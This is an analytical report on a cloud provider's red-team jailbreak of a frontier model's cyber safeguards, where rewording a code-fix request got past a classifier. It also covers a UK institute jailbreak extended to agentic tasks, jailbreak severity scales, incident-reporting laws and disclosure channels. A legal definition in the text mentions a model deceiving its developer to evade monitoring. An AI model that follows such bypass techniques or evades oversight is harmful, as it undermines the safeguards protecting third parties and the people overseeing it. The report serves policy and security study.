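Anthropic said that "many" less capable models could find the flaws and named three as examples. It also said that every model it tested succeeded with the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap, and Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained nothing from using Amazon's technique on this code.

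The flaws in the code were either already public or planted by the researchers, and Anthropic itself called them relatively simple. When a test is so easy that every model passes, it can't show how much stronger one model is than another. Anthropic could truthfully say that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the researchers may not have given the model any task that required such capabilities.

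Amazon's researchers had good reasons to use planted or catalogued flaws. They could check the model's answers, and they avoided discovering new flaws that they would have had to disclose. But a more informative test would use code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If the jailbroken Fable 5 also found those flaws, the jailbreak would be serious. If the classifier stopped Fable 5, or the model did no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's description would look right. Neither company has published such a test.

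The newsletter Resilient Cyber claimed that Amazon's testing had found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tried, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This would be better evidence than Anthropic's retests because it would come from Amazon, which made the original finding, but I would not give it much weight without confirmation. Moussouris's account supports only part of the claim, since she says the researchers put their requests to Mythos and Opus as well as Fable 5.

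Anthropic's account also seems to conflict with its own rules. In early July, Anthropic listed what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It classed the discovery of flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and much of that category falls within the safety margin. But it classed exploit development as high-risk and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The list makes no exception for exploits that other models can write. By that standard, it looks like the safeguards should have stopped the single exploit demonstration, and "routine defensive cybersecurity work" describes it too favorably.

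### What the security experts argued

Moussouris has unusually relevant experience. She co-authored the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says Anthropic is not paying her.

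Moussouris also had experience with export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list in language so broad that it covered ordinary defensive work. She spent years in the US expert group that negotiated exemptions. She therefore knew how export rules can hurt defenders, and was probably inclined to see the same mistake in the Fable 5 order.

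She argues that defenders need exactly what the model did, because they have to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and a model that refuses to help leaves them worse off. She concluded that the technique was "not a guardrail bypass" at all. That conclusion is too strong, because Fable 5 refused one version of the request and accepted another, and Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass. Her point about the technique's value to defenders is stronger, and it doesn't depend on what the technique is called.

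On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, and other security specialists published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as SC Media reported. About 100 people had signed when Kahn wrote about it the next day, and nearly 150 had signed when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories conceded that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but said they are not uniquely good at it. They said that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi 2.7 could replicate the capabilities in the research. They asked the government to lift the controls and to base any future rules on scientific evaluation, with time for developers to fix problems.

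The signatories mostly relied on other people's descriptions of the report. They introduced their claims about it with "It is our understanding", and Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. The number of signatories is good evidence that security professionals value these models and already use rival ones for similar work, but it adds very little to Moussouris's account of what Amazon found.

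### The administration's case

The administration has not published a technical assessment. In public, it called the source of the finding a "highly credible trusted partner", as CNAS noted. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, officials feared that people would jailbreak Fable 5 and gain the capabilities that Anthropic itself had described as dangerous, and the Amazon report convinced them that this would happen soon.

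On this view, it hardly matters that the flaws in the report were simple. Anthropic had said the model was safe to release because of its safeguards, which it called the strongest it had ever applied. Researchers got past them within two days of the launch by rewording a request. An official could reasonably wonder how much a determined attacker could do in a month.

A jailbreak developed by the UK AI Security Institute was another reason to worry, besides Amazon's report. According to CNAS's account of Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the institute developed the jailbreak within hours for single exchanges and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works through many steps as an agent. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but this one appears to have gotten further past the model's safeguards than anything in the descriptions of Amazon's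 work.

Getting a borderline answer from the model, within its safety margin, doesn't prove that anyone could get a dangerous one. To support its case, the administration needed evidence that the same technique, or a modest extension of it, would get the model to help with something seriously harmful. Officials may have had such evidence, but they haven't shown it.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's report of CAISI's opinion, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, not the severity of Amazon's technique. Lutnick didn't assess the technique in his public statement either.

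No independent body has published a reproduction of the Amazon technique or a rating of its severity. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the jailbreak as minor at most, in agreement with Anthropic, but states that this judgement is based on very limited knowledge of the specifics. Nearly every other outside opinion has the same limitation.

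### The fix and its cost

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic, however, reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Anthropic was able to block the technique, contrary to what she said, but she correctly predicted which users blocking it would inconvenience. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It has not said how much more often, so nobody outside the company can weigh this drawback against the benefit. The 99% figure covers only the specific technique in the report, and an attacker would try others.

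When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says found the same flaws. A user who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same help from the older model. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, but it also means that the fix made little difference to what an attacker could do with this code. The fix is useful in harder cases, where Fable 5 might have found something that Opus 4.8 would miss.

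Amazon has said little about how serious it thought its finding was. In the post reproduced by HKU SPACE, Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, wrote that the guardrails' most important purpose is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She said the latest version allowed strong reasoning without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities. She did not say whether the earlier version had given them such capabilities.

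### The industry's severity scale

There was no agreed definition of "serious" during much of this argument. According to Politico, as cited in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, the White House and Anthropic began working on common criteria while the export controls were still in force. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed four criteria that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early draft a few days later, with a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

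The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* called it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that one was based on the other. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Nobody appears to have published an official score for the Amazon finding under either Anthropic's draft or the Forum's framework.

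Both versions use the same four ideas, though the Forum changes some of the names and scores each from zero to three.

The most important factor is capability gain, which is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other AI models and ordinary hacking tools already allow. Anthropic's draft gives its top score to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. The Forum gives its top score when the jailbroken model performs about as well in an attack as it would with no safeguards.

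Breadth measures how many targets or tasks the same technique works on. Anthropic gives a score of zero to a technique that works on only one vulnerability. The Forum gives a score of three to a technique that works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

Ease of weaponisation measures how much effort someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic separates this from capability gain, which concerns hacking expertise. A jailbreak might produce output that impresses expert hackers and still require unusual skill with language models to use. The Forum gives a score of zero if a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout, and three if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.

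Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The score is high if the technique is public or so obvious that it might as well be. In Anthropic's draft, the score is zero if finding the technique takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance when even a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The Forum also lets capability gain limit the overall rating, but stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless and that companies should still handle it through their ordinary procedures.

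*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of Anthropic's scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A database attack that the model could have copied from a common tutorial gets CJS-0.

Another of Anthropic's examples shows how much the score depends on timing. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

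Because this baseline moves, new jailbreaks score lower as more companies release models that can help attackers. Each one adds less to what attackers already have, even though the overall danger has grown. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older scheme in which 40% of the score depends on how many of the tested vendors and models a technique affects, so a jailbreak that works on all of them is rated as more severe. The industry scale is better suited to deciding what to do about one jailbreak in one model, while 0DIN's better measures how widespread a weakness is.

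### The CNAS scheme

CNAS proposed its own criteria in June, as part of a standing process that the government would run. They overlap with the industry's but divide the problem differently:

- Universality asks whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one field, or across several fields. It resembles breadth, but can extend beyond cybersecurity to subjects such as biological weapons.
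- Depth asks whether the jailbreak survives only one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. The industry scale has no separate criterion for this.
- Unlocks asks how dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere. It is close to capability gain.
- Diffusion asks how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who reads a published prompt. It covers discoverability and part of ease of weaponisation.

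Depth is a useful addition because a model that keeps cooperating for hours can do much of the attacker's work, while one that answers a single forbidden question has given away some information. The UK institute's progress from single exchanges to agentic tasks would raise its jailbreak's depth rating considerably, but the industry scale would reflect the change only indirectly. But CNAS gives no numbers and no rule for combining its four criteria, so two officials could agree on all of them and still disagree about the overall severity.

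### Scoring two jailbreaks

Suppose that a criminal group has a prompt that makes Fable 5 help with almost any hacking task, and is already using it to break into companies. This is imaginary, but not far-fetched. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks and that researchers have found universal ones in some of the most advanced models. A reasonable scorer might compare it with the Amazon finding like this:

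| Criterion | Amazon finding | Imagined universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None or low: weaker models reproduced the reported results | High: criminals get close to the full abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Low: it worked on several flaws, but within one kind of task | High: it works for finding flaws, writing malware and much else |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low to medium: the wording was simple, but the researchers did several steps by hand | High: criminals are already running attacks with it |
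| Discoverability | Medium to high: a programmer might use similar wording by accident | Medium to high: it is circulating among criminals, though perhaps not publicly |

Any sensible scheme would rate the imagined jailbreak as critical or close to it. So would CNAS's criteria, especially if the model kept complying through long tasks. Under Anthropic's draft, the Amazon finding is rated CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero.

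Fair scorers could disagree about that score of zero. One might score only what the researchers demonstrated, and would find that other models could do all of it. Another might score what the technique could plausibly make possible, and would want to know how the bypassed model performs on difficult code before ruling out any gain. Anthropic's definition refers to how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which doesn't settle which approach is right.

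The choice has a large effect on the result because the other three scores count only if this one is above zero. With even a low positive score, a technique that is easy to find could move up the scale quickly. The evidence published so far supports a zero for the demonstrated results, but a cautious scorer could leave the rating provisional until someone runs the harder test.

Accounts of the exploit also differ. Anthropic says the model wrote the demonstration, whereas Moussouris describes a manual, multistage process. A scorer who accepted Anthropic's account would rate the technique easier to weaponise than one who accepted hers, even though Anthropic argues that the finding was minor.

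The discoverability score depends on the date. When Jassy called Bessent on 11 June, apparently only a few companies and officials knew the technique, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero under Anthropic's draft. A scorer might still have given it a high mark because the wording was so ordinary. By 15 June, Moussouris had described it on her company's website and Fortune had put the key phrase in a headline, so any scorer would have given it the full score.

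## Does the law or a contract require the finder to report?

None of the main US and EU laws on reporting AI incidents or software flaws required Amazon to tell the US government about its Fable 5 finding. These laws place the duty on the company that made the model or product, and most of them apply only once someone has suffered harm or an attacker has used the flaw. Amazon may have had obligations under its contracts with Anthropic, but neither company includes the most relevant of those contracts in the terms it posts for customers.

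### Who must report, and when

The US reporting duties come from three state laws. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Only California's law was in force when Jassy called Bessent. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

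The start date in Illinois is slightly uncertain because the reporting section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no date of its own. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's summary, gives 1 January 2027, which fits the state's usual rule for bills passed before June.

The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software products.

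| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe it occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
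| Illinois SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, on the same test | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Probably from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix | A national cybersecurity team and the EU agency ENISA | Since 11 September 2026 |

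All three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident could soon kill or badly injure someone.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all train their own models, so any of them might be a frontier developer as well as a host. But SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. These laws therefore don't require a company to report a problem in another company's model, such as Claude, however serious the problem is.

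### Would the Fable 5 finding have counted?

Suppose that Anthropic had made the same discovery itself. It would still have had nothing to report under the state laws, assuming Fable 5 is large enough for them to apply. A critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
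- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Amazon's researchers typed requests and read the answers, which did not require the model's weights. Nobody has identified a victim, and the model did not deceive Anthropic. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it covers a model that deceives its developer, not a person who gets past a safeguard by rewording a request.

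"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight".

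The last condition excludes a lot of ordinary hacking. If criminals used a universal jailbreak to make Fable 5 help them break into companies, but directed the work themselves, the attack might not qualify even if it caused $2 billion in damage. The argument that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control looks weak, because the model would be following its users' instructions.

The laws also exclude information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do the same work. That comparison wouldn't help under this exclusion, because all three are foundation models. The public catalogues that list some of the flaws Amazon used would help more.

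Telling the developer can still have legal consequences. In New York and Illinois, a cloud provider's report could give the developer enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which can start the 72-hour reporting period. Anthropic would then have to notify the state even if the provider told nobody else. A developer that failed to do so could face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. California's limit is $1 million per violation. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million are subject to them.

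### Outsiders may report to the states

All three laws allow a "member of the public" to report a critical safety incident. California already has a web portal for this, and developers and the public can submit reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. None of the laws defines "member of the public" or limits the term to individuals, so a company could probably use the portal.

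The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider such as Amazon must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which would have been difficult for a bypass with no known victim.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, as do the California and Illinois laws. But a finder who reports to a state can't assume that the finding will stay there, because the states can pass reports to other government bodies, including federal ones. Before they do so, California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. New York officials may consider these risks but don't have to.

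### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

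This covers more than the state laws do. An attack that badly disrupted one hospital could count as a serious incident even if it caused fewer than 50 casualties, and whether or not a person was directing the model. But the Fable 5 bypass had not led to any known harm, so it would not have counted.

The Act defines the provider as the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For Claude that is Anthropic, even when AWS runs the software. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed, replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. A provider has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The code also calls on providers to make it easier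 for outsiders to tell them about incidents, but it does not require Amazon to report on Anthropic's model.

The Cyber Resilience Act looks closer to the Fable 5 case, because it covers vulnerabilities that may not have caused damage yet. But manufacturers have to report a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. Amazon's researchers were testing, and under the Act's introductory notes, flaws people find through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification.

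It is also doubtful that the Act covers Fable 5. The Act applies to products with digital elements, including any remote computing they need to perform their functions. A model that customers reach only over the internet is more like a standalone online service, which the Act generally leaves to other laws. The Act would more likely cover an app that depends on the model and that a developer ships to customers' computers.

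From December 2027, one provision of the Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its own product to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. This rule might cover a company that built software around another firm's model, if lawyers accept that the model is a component and a jailbreak is a vulnerability. But the company would have to tell the model's maker, not the government. The Act also lets anyone report vulnerabilities to the authorities voluntarily.

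China goes further and requires companies to tell the government about flaws in their products soon after learning of them, but this duty also falls mainly on the maker.

### Protection for a voluntary report

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can give some legal protection to a US company that voluntarily shares security information, but it doesn't require companies to share anything. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes it as a framework for companies to share threat information with the government and with each other. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the Act limits liability for sharing, exempts the shared information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and prevents a company from losing legal privileges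 by handing it over.

The Act is in force but may soon expire. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since passed short extensions. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the extension President Trump signed in February 2026 was retroactive to the original expiry and ran until 30 September 2026. The Act therefore covered the week of the Fable 5 calls. A later stopgap extends it until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

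A longer renewal has stalled. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but a Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee on homeland security, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Congress returned from Thanksgiving on 30 November with no agreed plan to fund the government after 11 December, though CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another stopgap looked inevitable. Earlier funding bills have extended the Act, so the next one might too.

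A jailbreak does not fit neatly under the Act, even while it is in force. The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator can be information that describes a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. At first sight, a technique for getting past Fable 5's classifier seems to qualify.

The difficulty is that the Act defines a security control as something that protects a computer system, or the information on it, from unauthorised efforts to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A password system does this, but Fable 5's classifier mostly protects other people's systems from harm that Fable 5's answers might enable. When a user gets a forbidden answer, Anthropic's servers keep working and its data stays private. The Act also excludes from its definition of a cybersecurity threat any action that solely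 violates a consumer's terms of service, and many jailbreaks that never lead to an attack come close to that.

A company could answer that attackers might use the technique against real systems, and that the Act's list of indicators ends with a catch-all for other attributes of a cybersecurity threat. This argument would be quite strong if criminals were already using the jailbreak, since the report would then describe attacks on identifiable victims. It is weaker for an experiment on planted and publicly catalogued flaws, so a cautious lawyer would not promise Amazon that the Act covered its report.

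The legal protections also depend on how a company shares the information. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* says they apply to qualifying information shared in accordance with the statute. A company that shares information with the federal government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's electronic process, with a few exceptions, such as when a regulated company talks to its own regulator. Jassy's call to the Treasury Secretary probably wouldn't have been protected, even if the finding itself was qualifying information.

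The Act also bars officials from using indicators they receive under it to regulate another company's lawful activities, although they may use them to inform some cybersecurity rules. If Amazon had sent its report through the protected process, and the report had counted as an indicator, Anthropic might have been able to argue that the Commerce Department could not base the export control directive on it. A finder that reports by telephone gives up some protection for itself and possibly for the developer.

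### What contracts can add or forbid

Developers' public terms mainly restrict testing. Anthropic's usage policy forbids users from deliberately bypassing its products' restrictions to produce harmful output without Anthropic's authorisation. OpenAI's terms also forbid users from bypassing its protective measures. A customer that jailbreaks a model without permission could lose its account, even if it only wanted to warn people.

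Amazon's testers probably had some form of permission. In a statement that HKU SPACE reproduced, AWS says its red team worked with Anthropic on Fable's protections. But permission to test doesn't determine who may see the results. The developer could allow testing on the condition that the testers report only to it, or it could say nothing about disclosure.

A rule about reporting would most likely be in the hosting agreement between Amazon and Anthropic. The agreement could require Amazon to notify Anthropic within a set number of hours, name the people who may receive a finding, or let either company go to the authorities about a national security risk. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States usually has to file its important contracts with the securities regulator, often with sensitive parts blacked out. Anthropic's share offering could therefore make parts of the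 agreement public.

Confidentiality is a bigger issue in early-access programmes such as Project Glasswing, in which Amazon was a partner. A company that tries an unreleased model may receive technical documents that ordinary customers don't see, so the developer has good reason to insist on confidentiality. If testers find a flaw through a product that anyone can buy, the developer will have a harder time claiming that the flaw is its secret, though a broadly worded contract could still cover the finding.

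Confidentiality clauses usually have an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Because no statute required Amazon to tell the government, Amazon could not have relied on this exception. It would have needed a different exception, Anthropic's consent, or a contract that didn't treat the finding as confidential. US courts often refuse to enforce a promise to conceal a crime, but a bypass that researchers demonstrate on test code isn't a crime. The 2015 Act expressly leaves companies' contracts with each other in place, so it gives a company little basis for breaking a promise of confidentiality.

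None of the main accounts of the June dispute reports that Anthropic accused Amazon of breaking a contract. The agreements may have allowed the call. Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons not to sue Amazon, which was its investor, customer and host.

A contract can also create a duty to share. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the Jailbreak Rating Framework, has an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Amazon and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists three subjects the agreement covers: exploitable flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats of unauthorised access to or manipulation of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Amazon's finding looks like an exploitable flaw, but the institute found the details of how the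 agreement works unclear. The agreement is also for sharing between companies, so a finding shared under it would not automatically reach an official.

Government contracts can require reports to officials. US defence contractors, for example, have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect certain systems or data. These reporting clauses protect the government's information and the contractor's ability to do its work. A cloud provider that found a weakness in a commercial model wouldn't ordinarily have an incident to report under them.

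Developers can also take on extra duties. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the US government quicker notice of serious jailbreaks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a large developer that writes such a promise into its framework can be penalized in California for breaking it. A promise made only in a blog post or a meeting is much harder to enforce.

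Individual employees have some protection that their employers' contracts can't remove. In California, a frontier developer may not stop staff who work on critical safety incidents from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, and Illinois has a similar rule. But the rule covers only a developer's own employees, reporting dangers from that developer's activities. An Amazon tester who went to the authorities alone about Anthropic's model would not be covered, though more general whistleblower laws might help.

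### A duty that works: child sexual abuse material

US law requires online platforms to report one kind of finding, apparent child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a provider that learns of such material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. A large provider that repeatedly and knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $1 million. AWS reports such images on Bedrock under this law.

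Federal law defines the material the provider is looking for and makes possessing it a crime, and software can recognise copies of known images. Some cases are hard, but a reviewer can often decide by looking at the image. Inspection alone would not have settled the Fable 5 finding, because the important request was roughly "fix this code", which programmers type every day. Moussouris and Anthropic disagreed about whether getting an answer to it was even a bypass, and judging the finding's severity required tests on at least eight other models.

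Section 2258A also names one recipient, so a Bedrock reviewer who finds an illegal image doesn't have to choose between a regulator, an intelligence agency and a cabinet secretary. The company also knows in advance roughly what the recipient will do with the report. Amazon's finding, by contrast, went through the White House and the Treasury before the Commerce Department acted.

Federal law blocks most civil claims and criminal charges against providers over the reports they must make, unless they act with malice, recklessness or other serious misconduct. The protection covers exactly the material they must report, so they don't have to wonder whether a report fits the definition, as Amazon would under the 2015 Act.

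The duty also covers only what platforms actually know about, and the law does not require them to search. This avoids some constitutional problems, since courts might treat a company as the government's agent if the government compels it to search. But it also lets a company reduce its obligations by looking less. A duty to report jailbreaks would have the same problem. Red teams exist to find jailbreaks and every model has some, so a provider that had to report each one to the government might test its partners' models less often.

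Misuse in progress is much closer to the child-protection model. If a provider sees a customer using a jailbroken model to break into a hospital, the customer's conduct is already a crime, the provider may hold logs that identify the account, and the police are an obvious place to report it. A legislature could write a workable duty to report such cases without first deciding how dangerous a jailbreak must be before it has to be reported.

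## Which channels can the finder use?

Amazon had to choose where to send its finding because no law specified a recipient. A finder would normally go first to the developer, then to organisations that pass reports between companies, then to government bodies with technical staff, and would publish last, if at all. The order matters because some channels impose confidentiality terms that can prevent the finder from using the next one.

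### The developer

Only the developer can retrain a model or its classifiers, so a report sent anywhere else eventually has to reach it. A cloud provider finds this easier than an independent researcher does, because it already works with the developer's engineers. It may still need a public channel if its usual contacts don't respond. Anthropic has at least three, with very different terms:

- The general bug bounty runs on HackerOne, a platform that handles security reports for many companies, and covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Anthropic treats jailbreaks as out of scope there. It asks finders to email them to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce the behaviour.
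- The model safety bounty covers universal jailbreaks, and researchers have to apply. Anthropic gives those it accepts free access to its most advanced model with the current classifiers, and they can send reports at any time. According to AI Frontiers, they must also sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed.
- The cyber jailbreak programme opened when Fable 5 returned in July. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

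Amazon's finding would have fitted the cyber jailbreak programme, but Anthropic opened it about three weeks too late. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, writing in AI Frontiers, think pressure after the shutdown led Anthropic to make this programme more open than the one for chemical and biological weapons. They doubt that the severity of the risk explains the difference.

On 30 June, Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, it promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It set no deadline for confirming severity or for fixing anything less serious.

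A developer can reproduce a jailbreak more easily than anyone else, but it also decides how serious the jailbreak is. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. In his experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee they will act. A cloud provider has more commercial influence than a small non-profit, but the June dispute suggests it can face the same disagreement.

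Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their disclosure programmes. *FLARE-AI* gives a slightly more favourable picture of Google, whose programme accepts three of four categories of prompt attack and sends reports of forbidden content to other channels. One of these is a thumbs-down button, which has no space for explaining how the jailbreak works. Google argues that such problems need long-term work by several disciplines and don't suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples.

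Even a finder who writes to a dedicated address may not reach a person. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some developers avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence, but they don't have direct evidence that this happened in his case.

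Non-disclosure agreements can also keep a finder from escalating. The agreement for OpenAI's bounty for biological and chemical jailbreaks covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A provider that submitted a finding under such terms might be unable to tell an official or the developer of another model with the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these agreements to include explicit exceptions for governments and other affected developers. Until they do, a provider should check the terms before submitting anything, since going through its ordinary contacts with the developer may leave it freer to share the finding.

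A report to Anthropic may now reach the government anyway. Anthropic has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can have them tested. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it considered the Amazon finding minor.

### The Frontier Model Forum

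A provider can also tell other AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the member firms signed its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The agreement covers findings like Amazon's, because *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities that members can share. A member could also use the agreement to report that a model was dangerously good at hacking, even if its safeguards were working. The agreement is voluntary, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, so Amazon did not have to share its finding through it.

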